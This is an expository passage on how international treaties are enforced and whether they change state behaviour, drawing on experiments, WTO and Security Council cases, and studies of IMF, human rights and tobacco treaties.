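Experiments can test how people respond to these incentives when the payoffs are known exactly. In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm found that voluntary coalitions did about as badly as theory predicts. When the rules forced everyone to negotiate a lowest common denominator, groups often came close to the best possible result. This supports Barrett's view that the freedom to stay out is a large part of the problem.

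Barrett and Dannenberg tested whether linking a public good to trade would help. They recruited 600 students at two German universities, who played 25 rounds for money in groups of five. In each round, a player handed in a red card to contribute to the public good or a black card to stay out. The instructions mentioned neither trade nor public goods.

In the version with low gains from trade, a player in the ordinary game always earned 3 tokens more by not contributing. In the linked game, contributors and non-contributors in effect put tariffs on each other. A player whose four partners all contributed earned 14 tokens by contributing and 13 by not contributing. If only three partners contributed, the player earned 11 by contributing and 12 by not contributing. Players therefore earned more by contributing only if all four partners did so too. In the version with high gains from trade, they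 earned more by contributing if at least three partners did.

Every group played the ordinary game for five rounds, then voted on which game to play for the next five. There were four such votes in all. Under the unilateral rule, one vote was enough to move the whole group to the linked game, and everyone remained free to contribute or not. Under the multilateral rule, linking needed three votes out of five when the gains from trade were high and four when they were low. If linking passed, those who had voted for it had to contribute. The multilateral rule thus worked like a treaty with a minimum-participation clause.

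| Gains from trade and rule | Groups linking after first vote | Contributions in those groups | Groups linking after last vote | Contributions in those groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High, unilateral** | 80% | 85% | 80% | 94% |
| **High, multilateral** | 50% | 98% | 95% | 99% |
| **Low, unilateral** | 100% | 58% | 75% | 72% |
| **Low, multilateral** | 40% | 100% | 75% | 100% |

In the opening rounds, before anyone could link, between 40 and 46 per cent of players contributed. Linking usually raised this share a great deal, but the linking rule made a large difference when the gains from trade were low. Under the unilateral rule, every group tried linking immediately, and fewer than half managed to coordinate. Groups that failed seldom recovered. Under the multilateral rule, groups were slower to try but almost always succeeded when they did.

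Barrett and Dannenberg also ran a version that required the same majority but let players who voted to link choose not to contribute. It did no better than the unilateral rule. So the vote alone did not help, and the players needed to know that the others were committed.

The software enforced that commitment, and no treaty can count on such enforcement, so the experiment is better evidence about joining than about compliance. The software also guaranteed the benefits of free trade to any group that chose not to link. Governments that threaten each other with tariffs have no such guarantee, and a failed threat may damage the trade cooperation they already have.

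## Enforcement without a government

Unlike Barrett and Dannenberg's players, the members of a treaty have no software to hold them to their word. They have to make breaking a promise worse for a state than keeping it.

Enforcement means imposing a loss on a violator so that the violator or others watching will keep the rule. Inside a country, a central authority does this and can use force if it has to. A driver who ignores enough parking tickets may lose the car. Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) argue in *Outcasting* that enforcement can work without a central authority or force. The World Health Organization can suspend the vote of a member that doesn't pay its dues, which requires no police. In medieval Iceland, ordinary people punished outlaws, mostly by refusing to deal with them. Likewise, international law usually leaves punishment to other states.

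### Reciprocity

The Boundary Waters Treaty of 1909 limits how far the United States and Canada can obstruct or divert water that flows between them. Each could gain by diverting water on its own side of the border. Guzman (2006), in *The Promise of International Law*, explains that neither does so because each gains more from the treaty than it would from breaching it once and having the other side breach in return. This is an example of reciprocity in a repeated game, where each state keeps its promise only as long as the other does.

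Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if one party to a two-state treaty commits a serious breach, the other may suspend or end the treaty. In a larger treaty, a state that the breach especially affects may suspend the terms between itself and the violator.

Reciprocity suits trade between two states because each can withdraw benefits it gives the other. If one country breaks its promise to admit its neighbour's steel, the neighbour can tax the first country's cheese until its steel is admitted again. The tax also helps the neighbour's own cheesemakers. The World Trade Organization (WTO) builds on this. Guzman gives the example of a member that temporarily raises tariffs to protect a struggling industry. It is supposed to compensate the countries whose exports suffer, and if it does not, they may withdraw concessions of roughly equal value.

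Governments cannot enforce human rights treaties by retaliating in kind. If one government tortures its citizens, other governments would break the law by torturing theirs in response, and would put no pressure on the first. Hoffman, Caleo and colleagues add that the parties to a human rights treaty are not exchanging benefits (*Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance*, 2015). These treaties therefore rely on reports, monitoring and complaints by individuals.

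If a state violated a clean air agreement, others could respond by polluting too, but they would also pollute their own air. Guzman accepts that reciprocity works badly when states cannot exclude a violator from a public good.

### Retaliation and who pays for it

States can also respond with a penalty that hurts both the violator and themselves, which Guzman calls pure retaliation. For instance, a country that stops selling machinery to a violator loses the sales.

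International law permits countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be illegal but become lawful as a response to another state's wrong. They must be in proportion to the injury and end once the violator complies. No court has to approve them first, so each side can act on its own belief that it is the injured one. In 1978, an American airline began moving its Paris passengers to a smaller plane in London. France thought this broke the two countries' air agreement and sent one of the airline's flights back to London without letting anyone off. The United States thought France had broken the agreement and ordered French airlines to file all their schedules for American routes. It lifted the order after the two governments agreed to go to arbitration.

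France and the United States each had a direct interest in responding. But when a breach harms many states a little, none may have enough reason to act. Suppose a violation harms each of ten states by 4 points, and any one of them could end it with an embargo that would make the state imposing it lose 6. The embargo would save the group 40 points, but no state gains by imposing it alone, and each would prefer that another do it.

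Punishing free riders is thus a public good, with a free-rider problem of its own. Goldsmith and Posner argue that to make punishment reliable, states would have to punish every violator, then every state that failed to punish a violator, and so on. Guzman agrees that a treaty with nothing else to support it would probably fail.

The penalty may also fail to reach the states it is meant to influence. Antibiotics lose their power faster when farmers use them to fatten animals, and resistant bacteria cross borders. A country could refuse meat from states that permit the practice, but Hoffman and colleagues point out that only 34 countries could export meat to the United States at the time. An American ban would have put no pressure on the rest. They also warn that wider sanctions can harm the poorest people in the target country most.

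### Reputation

A government gives up nothing by thinking less of a state that has broken its word. If a bad reputation does a state enough harm, it could deter violations without any government having to volunteer to punish them.

*Reputation and International Law* (Guzman, 2006) explains how this would work. A state that others trust can get more in return for its promises, because its partners expect it to keep them. A state that breaks a treaty therefore gets worse terms in later negotiations. How much worse depends on what the other states expected. They expect a state with a good reputation to comply as long as it loses no more than some amount *X* by complying, and a state with a bad reputation to comply only up to a smaller amount *Y*. The table shows what follows if *X* is 6 and *Y* is 2.

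| Cost of complying | State with a good reputation | State with a bad reputation |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Others expect it to comply, so a breach damages its reputation | Others expect it to comply, so a breach damages its reputation |
| **4** | Others expect it to comply, so a breach damages its reputation | Others expect a breach, so complying improves its reputation |
| **9** | Others expect a breach, so complying improves its reputation | Others expect a breach, so complying improves its reputation |

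A state cannot build a reputation by keeping easy promises. Iceland, for example, would earn no credit for keeping a promise not to invade Lesotho. A state also loses little from a breach that everyone expected, such as failing to carry out an environmental treaty during a civil war.

Guzman uses this theory against Goldsmith and Posner, who accept that states care about their reputations but give several reasons to doubt that this supports cooperation among many states. One reason, which they take from George Downs and Michael Jones, is that a state can have a good reputation in trade and a bad one in environmental matters. Guzman replies that such a state still has reason to keep its trade promises. That is true, but it gives the state little reason to keep its environmental ones. Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, notes that if breaking a human rights treaty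 damages a government's reputation only in human rights, the government can go on making trade and security agreements as before.

In his 2008 book *How International Law Works*, Guzman compared a violation's effect on a state's reputation to the ripples from a stone dropped in a lake, which weaken with distance but still spread. Brewster doubts that they always spread. For example, voters might elect a Green government that breaks a trade agreement because the agreement restricts environmental rules. Other states could reasonably trust that government less on trade and more on the environment.

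States may also want a reputation for toughness. A government that gives up disputed land because a court ordered it to may look honest to its trading partners but weak to its rivals. Guzman acknowledges that these reputations can conflict, but argues that the wish to seem reliable still gives states some reason to comply.

Concern for reputation probably does encourage states to comply, but Guzman's theory does not specify how much. Brewster's example is the steel tariffs that the United States imposed in 2002, in breach of WTO law. The tariffs may have damaged trust in every American promise for years, or only in promises about a few politically sensitive industries, and Guzman's theory is consistent with either. She also points out that governments, not states, decide whether to comply. A government with two years left in office will escape most of the later consequences, and if other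 states blame the government rather than the country, its successor may be able to repair the damage quickly.

Public goods pose a further difficulty. If a state breaks a climate treaty, the others will hardly want to exclude it from the next one, because they need its emissions cuts. Brewster suggests that a government worried about its record might even refuse a demanding treaty for fear of failing to comply. *Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court* (Opinio Juris, 2008) argues that neither reciprocity, retaliation nor reputation really applies to the court's founding treaty.

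### Exclusion

Hathaway and Shapiro call exclusion "outcasting", meaning the denial of the benefits of cooperation and membership to a violator. They consider it the main way international law is enforced. Their definition is broad enough to include reciprocity and some retaliation, but under it, states other than the victim can also take part, and they can withhold a different benefit from the one the violator denied to others.

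The international postal system is a simple case. Members of the Universal Postal Union have been able to stop carrying mail to and from a state that breaks the union's rules, even if that state has never interfered with their own letters. Losing postal service with every member is much more serious for a state than losing it with a single neighbour.

States can use exclusion against violations that reciprocity can't address, because they can withhold a different kind of benefit. The members of the European Convention on Human Rights can't answer torture with torture, but they can suspend or expel the offender from the Council of Europe, with its many treaties and programmes. The Montreal Protocol similarly provided for withholding trade. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives technical help with peaceful nuclear power to states that accept its inspections, and can withdraw it from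 those that obstruct them. It withdrew help from North Korea in 1994, but North Korea still built nuclear weapons, evidently because it valued them more than the help.

Hathaway and Shapiro acknowledge that exclusion has limits. It works only if the violator still has a benefit that it wants to keep. When the two wrote in 2011, Burma was so isolated that other states had little left to take away. Members also have to know who broke the rule, and the difficulty of finding out has long hampered action against ships that discharge oil at sea. If members exclude too many states, they may destroy the cooperation they were trying to protect.

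Hathaway and Shapiro's account refutes the claim that law cannot be enforced without police. It is a weaker objection to Posner's argument, which is about whether states will punish violators when doing so is expensive. Hathaway and Shapiro suggest making participation compulsory in such cases, but then someone has to punish the states that refuse. In a later book, Posner and Sykes start from the premise that international law must be self-enforcing, through the fear of retaliation.

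### How a WTO case runs

The WTO combines these means with something like a court. In 2026, the United States put an extra duty of 25 per cent on most Brazilian goods, and another of 12.5 per cent over allegations about forced labour. Brazil considered both illegal. The two governments held the required first talks on 25 September, without success. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), Brazil asked for a panel to judge the case on 24 November, and the United States refused.

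A member can refuse a panel only once. If the complainant asks again, the panel goes ahead unless every member, including the complainant, opposes it. In September 2026, Russia obtained a panel on its second request to examine the European Union's charge on the carbon in imported goods (TPM Consultants, *October 2026*, 2026).

The panel hears both sides and reports on whether the measure breaks WTO rules. The report becomes binding unless the loser appeals or all the members reject it. If the loser does not comply within a reasonable time, only the state that brought the case may retaliate, and only up to an amount the WTO has approved.

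Hathaway and Shapiro think the delay is useful. Governments often welcome an excuse to raise tariffs, and a ruling on who is in the wrong and how far the response can go makes it harder for a dispute to turn into a trade war. WTO retaliation also partly avoids the problem of finding a state willing to punish, because the injured state has its own reasons to act.

Enforcement by suspending obligations favours large economies, however. Antigua won a case against American restrictions on internet gambling and was allowed to suspend up to 21 million dollars a year of its intellectual property obligations, but by 2011 it had not done so. Hathaway and Shapiro attribute this partly to the sum, which was a small fraction of what Antigua had asked for, and partly to Antigua's dependence on the United States, which supplied 58 per cent of its imports in 2007. The same threat by the United States against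 Antigua would have been much more serious.

### Appeals into the void

The WTO's Appellate Body should have seven members, and three must hear each appeal. Each appointment requires a consensus of WTO members. The United States began blocking appointments because, it said, the body was inventing obligations that WTO members had never accepted. METI's *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body*, an account by Japan's economy ministry, describes how the terms of those serving on the body ended one after another until only one person remained in December 2019. A year later the body had no members.

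States still have the right to appeal, so one that loses before a panel can appeal to a body with no members, which lawyers call "appealing into the void." The panel's ruling then never becomes binding, and the winner never gets permission to retaliate.

This was still the position in late 2026. At the meeting where Brazil asked for its panel, a group of 132 members, represented by Colombia, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the vacancies, and the United States again refused. It had told members in October that it had found 56 examples of the body exceeding its powers between 2000 and 2019. The United States has given up a system that it used more than any other member. Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) puts the number of cases it has brought at 124.

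Some WTO members have built a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, which began in 2020 and sends appeals between its members to arbitrators. China, Brazil and the European Union belong to it. According to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*, it had 61 members by March 2026 and had decided two appeals. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* examines one of the two, over Colombia's duties on frozen fries, along with other cases. If either side is outside the arrangement, the loser can still block a ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases. The law firm Freshfields notes that some WTO members have passed laws that let them retaliate when this happens, without WTO permission.

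WTO members have continued to bring disputes. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) counts 55 new cases during the paralysis, as of October. In the two years to March 2026, members accepted five panel reports without an appeal and settled eight other disputes among themselves. But they also filed four appeals into the void in the year to September.

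The accepted reports suggest that many governments will follow a ruling they could have escaped, perhaps because they expect to win cases of their own later. The reports are weaker evidence about rulings that would be burdensome to obey, because losers have most reason to appeal those. The episode also shows how much the strongest enforcement system states have built still depends on consent, since one member could disable it by refusing to agree to appointments.

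### The Security Council

The UN Security Council comes closest to a central authority. Once it finds a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, it can order all UN members to cut trade, transport, communications or diplomatic relations with a state. It can also authorise force. Its sanctions do not have to be proportionate to the harm, and even states the violator has not wronged have to apply them.

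In 1992, the Council imposed sanctions on Libya, which it suspected of involvement in the bombing of one airliner over Scotland and another over Niger. States had to restrict air links, arms sales and diplomatic relations and, from 1993, freeze some Libyan funds. Libya surrendered two suspects for trial in 1999, and the Council lifted the sanctions in 2003. Hathaway and Shapiro argue that sanctions by the United Kingdom, Chad and Niger alone would have put little pressure on Libya. A compulsory order largely solved the problem of who would bear the cost of sanctions, although Libya took seven years to surrender the suspects.

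Such an order needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no vote against it from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. An abstention does not count as a veto, so the Libyan sanctions passed even though China abstained.

The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force. A permanent member can therefore veto measures against itself. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution that would have required it to withdraw from Ukraine. Many states imposed sanctions on Russia anyway, but each had to decide individually, and others kept trading with it.

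Permanent members can protect other states too. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the mandate of the experts who monitored the UN's sanctions on North Korea, which ended their work. The sanctions stayed in force, but the Council lost its main means of finding out who was breaking them.

### When outside coercion does harm

Scott and Stephan argue in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion* that states should not always want stronger enforcement, even when they can get it. They cite studies of contracts between individuals, some of which suggest that people become less willing to cooperate voluntarily when they face an outside penalty. If states behave similarly, giving a court or arbitrator too much power could make an agreement less valuable.

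Guzman's theory of reputation suggests one way that heavy penalties could weaken cooperation between states. If a state keeps a promise that it could profitably have broken, its partners learn that they can trust it. If any breach would have brought a heavy penalty, they learn much less and have less reason to risk a more ambitious agreement with it later. The penalty may also cover only what a judge can measure. Two states that share a river might stop voluntarily warning each other of floods once every exchange could become evidence in a lawsuit.

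Scott and Stephan, who do not object to courts in general, argue that the best mixture of outside coercion and self-enforcement depends on an agreement's aims and circumstances. They think national courts should not enforce an international agreement unless its makers clearly wanted them to. This is sensible advice for partners who already have good reasons to cooperate, but it matters less for a problem such as climate change, where there may be too little willing cooperation for outside coercion to crowd out. The evidence also comes from individuals, and a ministry may not resent a penalty as a person would.

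### Which problems each means can reach

| Means | Problems it can reach |
|---|---|
| **Reciprocity** | Exchanges in which each side can take the same benefit back from the other, such as market access, river water or landing rights |
| **Retaliation** | Breaches that hurt one state badly enough for it to pay for the punishment, or that states can punish cheaply |
| **Reputation** | Visible breaches that are only a little more attractive than complying, by governments that will soon need others' trust |
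| **Exclusion** | Human rights and public goods, if the members also control something else that the violator wants |
| **Security Council sanctions** | Threats to peace from states that have no veto and no protector with one |

A state that stays out of a treaty is harder to pressure than one that breaks it. Refusing to join is not a legal wrong, so it does not justify countermeasures or damage the state's reputation for keeping promises.

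Members can still deny an outsider benefits it has no right to, which makes exclusion the most promising means against free riders. But the benefit most worth denying is usually trade, and most states already have a right to trade under WTO rules. Hoffman and colleagues warn that an import ban could violate those rules if its purpose was to change how another country behaves at home. A group of states that wants to use trade against free riders may therefore have to fit its measures within an exception to the WTO's rules, or violate those rules to enforce its own agreement.

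## Compliance and effect: what the evidence on treaties shows

A treaty needs enforcement only if some of its members would otherwise break it. Many international lawyers think states comply with nearly all their treaties, with or without the threat of sanctions. Their critics reply that states comply because most treaties require very little of them. Counting violations cannot settle this dispute, because a state can comply with a treaty that has no effect on its behavior.

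### Full compliance and no effect

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze the number of their intercontinental missile launchers. The United States was not building any at the time, and the agreement let the Soviet Union finish the ones it had started, so both could comply without changing what they were doing. The freeze had an effect only if one of them would otherwise have begun building more later.

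A treaty can fail even when states comply with it. The members of the International Whaling Convention kept fully to the quotas its commission set, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

Suppose a country would emit 100 million tonnes of a pollutant a year without a treaty. The table shows what might happen under three treaties, in millions of tonnes.

| Treaty limit | Actual emissions | Does it comply? | Depth | Effect |
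|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100** | 100 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| **95** | 95 | Yes | 5 | 5 |
| **60** | 75 | No | 40 | 25 |

Depth here is the gap between the limit and what the country would have emitted anyway, and effect is the change that the treaty causes. The country breaks the last treaty, but that treaty does the most good. Anyone can check emissions against a limit, but researchers have to estimate the 100 million tonnes that the country would have emitted without a treaty, because nobody can observe that figure. Most of their disagreements are about how to estimate it.

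### Why states might comply without being threatened

The lawyer Louis Henkin wrote that nearly every state keeps nearly all its obligations nearly all the time. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, defend a similar view but note that nobody has produced evidence for Henkin's claim, and that it is hard to see how anyone could. Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to turn that record into a compliance rate. They think it is equally impossible to prove the opposite claim, that states violate their obligations whenever it suits them. They therefore treat a general tendency to comply as a working assumption that is useful to people who want to improve compliance.

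They give several reasons to find it plausible. Governments have limited time, so they do not constantly reassess the value of every treaty, and an official who proposes breaking one has to persuade colleagues who routinely follow the rules. Long negotiations also let states shape a treaty to their interests, and sometimes discover what those interests are. States would probably not take such care over the wording if they did not expect it to constrain them.

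Chayes and Chayes think a state that departs from a treaty has seldom decided to flout the law. Often the text is unclear, and in other cases the government lacks the means to comply. Any state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but a state that has promised to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 per cent must change how power stations and drivers behave, which takes laws, inspectors, expertise and money. Such changes also take time, so a state may fall short for years while making progress.

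On this view, sanctions are expensive, hard to organise, and the wrong remedy for most breaches. Members would do better to clarify the rules, help poorer states carry them out, and make everyone's conduct easier to see.

One of Chayes and Chayes's own examples shows how hard it is to tell confusion from cheating. The 1972 treaty on missile defence required the United States and the Soviet Union to place certain radars on the edge of their territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from its border, which was arguably still the edge, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union then built another at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Chayes and Chayes accept that this was a clear violation, and report that some observers thought the earlier American silence had encouraged it. If they were right, the Soviet Union used an ambiguous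 rule to test the limits, then went further because the United States had not responded.

### The orchestra that plays easy music

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high and enforcement rare, but deny that this makes enforcement unimportant. They explain why with a story about a school board member who wants to cut the music budget. She compares concerts in her own district, where orchestras have lost three-quarters of their rehearsals, with concerts in a district that has cut nothing. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. She has overlooked the possibility that her district's orchestras switched to easier pieces.

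States also choose which treaties to enter. If they avoid treaties they would be tempted to break, compliance with existing treaties will be high, but this is weak evidence of how states would behave under more demanding ones. This is known as a selection effect.

Chayes and Chayes had already conceded part of this, writing that states may refuse strict rules when compliance looks doubtful and settle for something looser. But they thought a loose agreement could lead to more serious cooperation, while Downs and colleagues doubted that states could get much further without better enforcement.

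Downs and colleagues illustrate their reasoning with a model of two states with tariffs of 100 per cent. As a treaty's tariff cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. Suppose each state values the next period at 95 per cent of the present one. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent will hold if cheating is punished with two periods of high tariffs. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19 per cent. These figures depend on the payoffs they chose, but the relationship between depth and punishment holds much more widely in games where states are tempted to cheat.

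Downs and colleagues also find that deeper cooperation came with stronger enforcement in the history of trade. When governments agreed on lower trade barriers in the 1990s, they replaced a system in which the accused state could block a ruling with one in which it could not. Downs and colleagues argue that governments would probably not have accepted the deeper cuts without this change.

The regulation of oil tankers is a more disputed case, because both sides cite it as evidence. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and ships discharged between three and thirty times the legal amount. New rules then required tankers to carry ballast water in separate tanks, so that it would not mix with oil. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, yet almost every owner installed them. Supporters of the managerial view say owners complied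 because violations of the new rule were easy to see. Downs and colleagues reply that ports could now detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which would lose its owner about $20,000 a day. The two explanations are compatible, since a port can detain a ship only if it can tell that the ship is breaking the rule.

Some breaches were plainly deliberate and cannot be explained by unclear wording or a lack of skill. While bound by the naval treaty that the main powers made after the First World War, Japan and Italy each built a cruiser 20 per cent larger than they had announced.

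Arms control also provides the most awkward cases for Downs and colleagues. The strategic arms reduction talks cut the nuclear warheads they covered by about 40 per cent, without provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet system was collapsing, so its earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what Russia would have done without a treaty. This is reasonable, but it also excludes some of the best evidence against their argument. They acknowledge that they chose their cases as counterexamples and not as a fair sample, and that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute resolution and enforcement combined.

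Barrett's criticism that both sides neglect participation also applies here, because clearer rules and stiffer penalties do not affect a state that does not join the treaty.

### Thirty years of currency restrictions

The selection problem is easiest to see in a long debate over Article VIII of the founding agreement of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries short of foreign currency. Under Article VIII, a member can promise not to restrict payments abroad for imports, interest and other ordinary bills. The promise is voluntary and permanent, and the IMF does not directly reward it.

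*International Law and State Behavior* (Simmons 2000) covers 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. In the raw data, countries that had promised not to restrict payments restricted them in 26 per cent of the years observed, compared with 76 per cent for other countries. But countries with healthier economies have less need for restrictions and are also more willing to promise not to use them. After allowing for economic conditions and for how recently a country had last used restrictions, Simmons estimated the probability of restrictions at 69 per cent with the promise and 87 per cent without it, which reduced the gap from 50 percentage points to 18. The gap was widest, at about 27 points, two years after a country had lifted its last restrictions, and had practically disappeared by the sixth year.

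Simmons attributes the effect to reputation. Investors and traders can take their business elsewhere, so a government that has promised openness loses more by breaking that promise. The IMF seems to have enforced little, since countries borrowing from it broke the promise more often than others. Countries with a strong rule of law broke it much less often, while democracy made no clear difference. Governments also tended to keep the promise when their neighbours kept it, which could reflect competition for the same investors or imitation.

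Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, replied that these controls were not enough. Governments chose whether to accept Article VIII, and the IMF usually encouraged them to do so only after they had removed most of their restrictions. Comparing countries that accepted with those that did not therefore reveals little about the effect of accepting. Among countries that eventually accepted, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent, and the fall began about four years before they accepted.

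Influences that nobody can measure directly, such as a government's belief in free markets, might lead a state both to sign and to avoid restrictions. Von Stein used a statistical model that allows for such hidden influences and found that the promise made restrictions 13 percentage points less likely in the first year after a country had lifted them, but had almost no effect after that. Von Stein concluded that the treaty mainly screens states, by showing investors which governments were already committed to openness, and does little to constrain them afterwards.

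In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) answered that a treaty commitment that is hard to make will attract governments that intend to keep it, and can also keep them complying when conditions get worse. Governments may have lifted restrictions early because they planned to sign, in which case the treaty also caused part of the change that came before signing. Simmons and Hopkins also found technical faults in von Stein's model, and showed that much of the difference between the two studies' results came from how each handled time.

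They used matching instead. For each country that signed, they looked for one that had not signed but had a similar record of restrictions, economy and trade policies. They found good matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66 signings. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely than their matches to have restrictions, although the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 43. Matching accounts only for differences that researchers can measure, so a hidden difference between the paired countries would still distort the result.

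In *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science* (2018), Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues reanalysed the data with a model that allows for hidden influences but makes less rigid assumptions about them. They concluded that each side was partly right.

| Study | Estimated fall in the probability of restrictions |
|---|---|
| **Simmons** | 18 points overall, 27 at the peak, almost none by the sixth year |
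| **Von Stein** | 13 points in the first year, almost none afterwards |
| **Simmons and Hopkins** | 24 points in the year after signing |
| **Braumoeller and colleagues** | 6 points on average for signatories, lasting at least ten years |

Braumoeller and colleagues also estimated that the promise would have changed the behaviour of non-signatories by about 10 points. They take this as evidence of screening, because the countries that stayed out were those that would have had to change more. However, their estimate of how strongly hidden influences linked signing to restrictions was very imprecise, and the true value could be zero.

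These four studies use largely the same records, so they do not amount to four separate confirmations. Each found some effect, but far less than the 50 points in the raw comparison. Further work on Article VIII by Warren and co-authors found that compliance also depends on whether the government has since moved to the left or right. A theory that treats the state as a single actor would leave out this factor.

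### Treaties that protect a state's own people

Human rights treaties are a harder test. Investors were watching the IMF's members, but a government that mistreats its own citizens may have nobody abroad with a strong reason to respond.

Oona Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) was the first large statistical study of these treaties' effects. It covers 166 countries over nearly forty years and looks at genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's place in politics. Countries that had ratified the relevant treaties generally had better records than those that had not. But once Hathaway controlled for other differences between the countries, ratification was often associated with worse conduct than would otherwise be expected.

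Hathaway argues that ratifying a treaty lets a government express support for human rights, and that other states give it credit whether or not it changes anything. Because monitoring is weak, a government can ratify to relieve pressure for reform. The finding fits this explanation, but it is weak evidence that treaties make governments more brutal. A government may ratify because its record is already attracting criticism. Ratification may also bring in more inspectors and reporters, who record abuses that would otherwise have stayed hidden. In either case, ratifying countries would look worse in the data even if the treaty had done no harm.

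Beth Simmons was more hopeful in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), which examines enforcement within countries. A ratified treaty can put an issue on a government's agenda, give people a legal argument in court, and give campaigners a public promise to organise around. Simmons expected ratification to matter most in countries between stable democracy and stable dictatorship, and found that it did. People in stable democracies already have most of these rights, and people under secure dictatorships can seldom sue or protest safely. People in the countries in between have both a reason to use the treaty and some chance of succeeding.

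To deal with selection, Simmons used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a country ratifies but have no other connection with its human rights record. For instance, researchers could compare countries whose rules make ratification slow with countries where it is quick. The comparison fails if those rules also affect human rights in some other way, which is hard to rule out.

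This account partly answers Posner's doubts about private groups as enforcers. Prisoners' families can use a treaty against torture without caring about international law in general. The people who gain when a state stops torturing mostly live in that state, where they may be able to sue or vote. The answer works less well for global public goods such as emissions cuts, because most of the people who gain from a state's cuts live elsewhere.

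### Smoking before and after a treaty

Another way to estimate a treaty's effect is to check whether a trend changed when countries adopted the treaty. In 2003, World Health Organization members adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which promotes measures such as higher tobacco taxes, smoke-free public places and limits on advertising. Nearly every country has since joined it.

Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and others evaluated the tobacco treaty in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control on global cigarette consumption* (2019), using figures from 1970 to 2015 for 71 countries, which covered more than 95 per cent of the world's cigarettes.

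Smoking was already declining before 2003, so simply comparing the years before and after would overstate the treaty's effect. Suppose consumption had been falling by 20 cigarettes per adult each year. If it kept falling by 20 after 2003, the treaty would have made no visible difference, even though people smoked less by 2015. If it began to fall by 50, the estimated effect would be the extra 30 a year. The researchers tested for such a change in the trend, and also used the figures up to 2003 to forecast consumption without the treaty.

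Neither method found a significant change in the worldwide decline in cigarette consumption. But adults in high-income and European countries smoked over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than forecasts based on the earlier trend predicted, while those in low- and middle-income and Asian countries smoked over 500 more.

The worldwide result makes a large, immediate global effect unlikely, but it does not show that the convention's measures fail. Many governments were slow to adopt them, and a treaty that works through national laws may have no sharp starting date. Some countries had also introduced such measures before 2003, so the earlier trend already includes part of their effect. The regional figures are also hard to interpret, because rising incomes and tobacco companies' shift in marketing towards poorer countries could have increased smoking there regardless of the treaty.

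### What 224 studies found

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), by Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, reviews 224 studies that evaluate treaties of all kinds. It combines the 82 stronger studies in a meta-analysis, which puts their results on a common scale so that researchers can analyse them together.

Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects their makers intended. Treaties on human rights, the environment, security, the conduct of war and the sea did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only treaty features negotiators can choose that were associated with better results.

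The rational-choice account would predict much of this, since trading partners and investors can withhold their business from a state that breaks its commitments, while members of an environmental treaty can seldom withhold the treaty's benefits from it. The result for enforcement also supports Downs over Chayes, who prefers remedies that do not require sanctions.

Another finding fits that account less well. When treaties did work, the pattern of results suggested that they worked more through socialisation, in which governments adopt the standards of the states around them, than through slower legal processes. If governments follow a treaty because they have come to see doing so as what respectable states do, then the wish to comply, which Goldsmith and Posner left out of their theory, matters.

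A defender of the theory could reply that leaders conform to gain other states' approval and the advantages that come with it. The studies in the meta-analysis can hardly exclude this, because they measure outcomes such as trade or pollution, not motives. It is similarly unclear whether this motive explains why some IMF members kept their promise when their neighbours did. Whatever the motive, the finding can help negotiators, because it suggests that a treaty's early influence depends partly on which other states visibly support it.

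The word "failed" in the title may also be too strong. A study that finds no clear effect may have had too little data to detect a modest one. The average for environmental treaties does not apply to every treaty in the group, since they range from detailed limits on particular chemicals to general declarations of concern.

### Which treaties get penalties

States choose which treaties to join and which ones to give enforcement mechanisms, so the result for enforcement is harder to interpret than it looks.

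Suppose there are twenty treaties, ten on easy problems and ten on hard ones. Without penalties, treaties succeed on 80 per cent of the easy problems and 20 per cent of the hard ones. Suppose also that penalties make no difference, but that governments accept them mainly where they expect to comply anyway, in eight of the treaties on easy problems and two of those on hard ones. Researchers who did not know which problems were hard would see the result in the first row of the table.

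| | Success with penalties | Success without penalties |
|---|---|---|
| **Penalties do nothing, and states put them mostly in easy treaties** | 68% | 32% |
| **Penalties add 20 points, and states put them mostly in hard treaties** | 52% | 68% |

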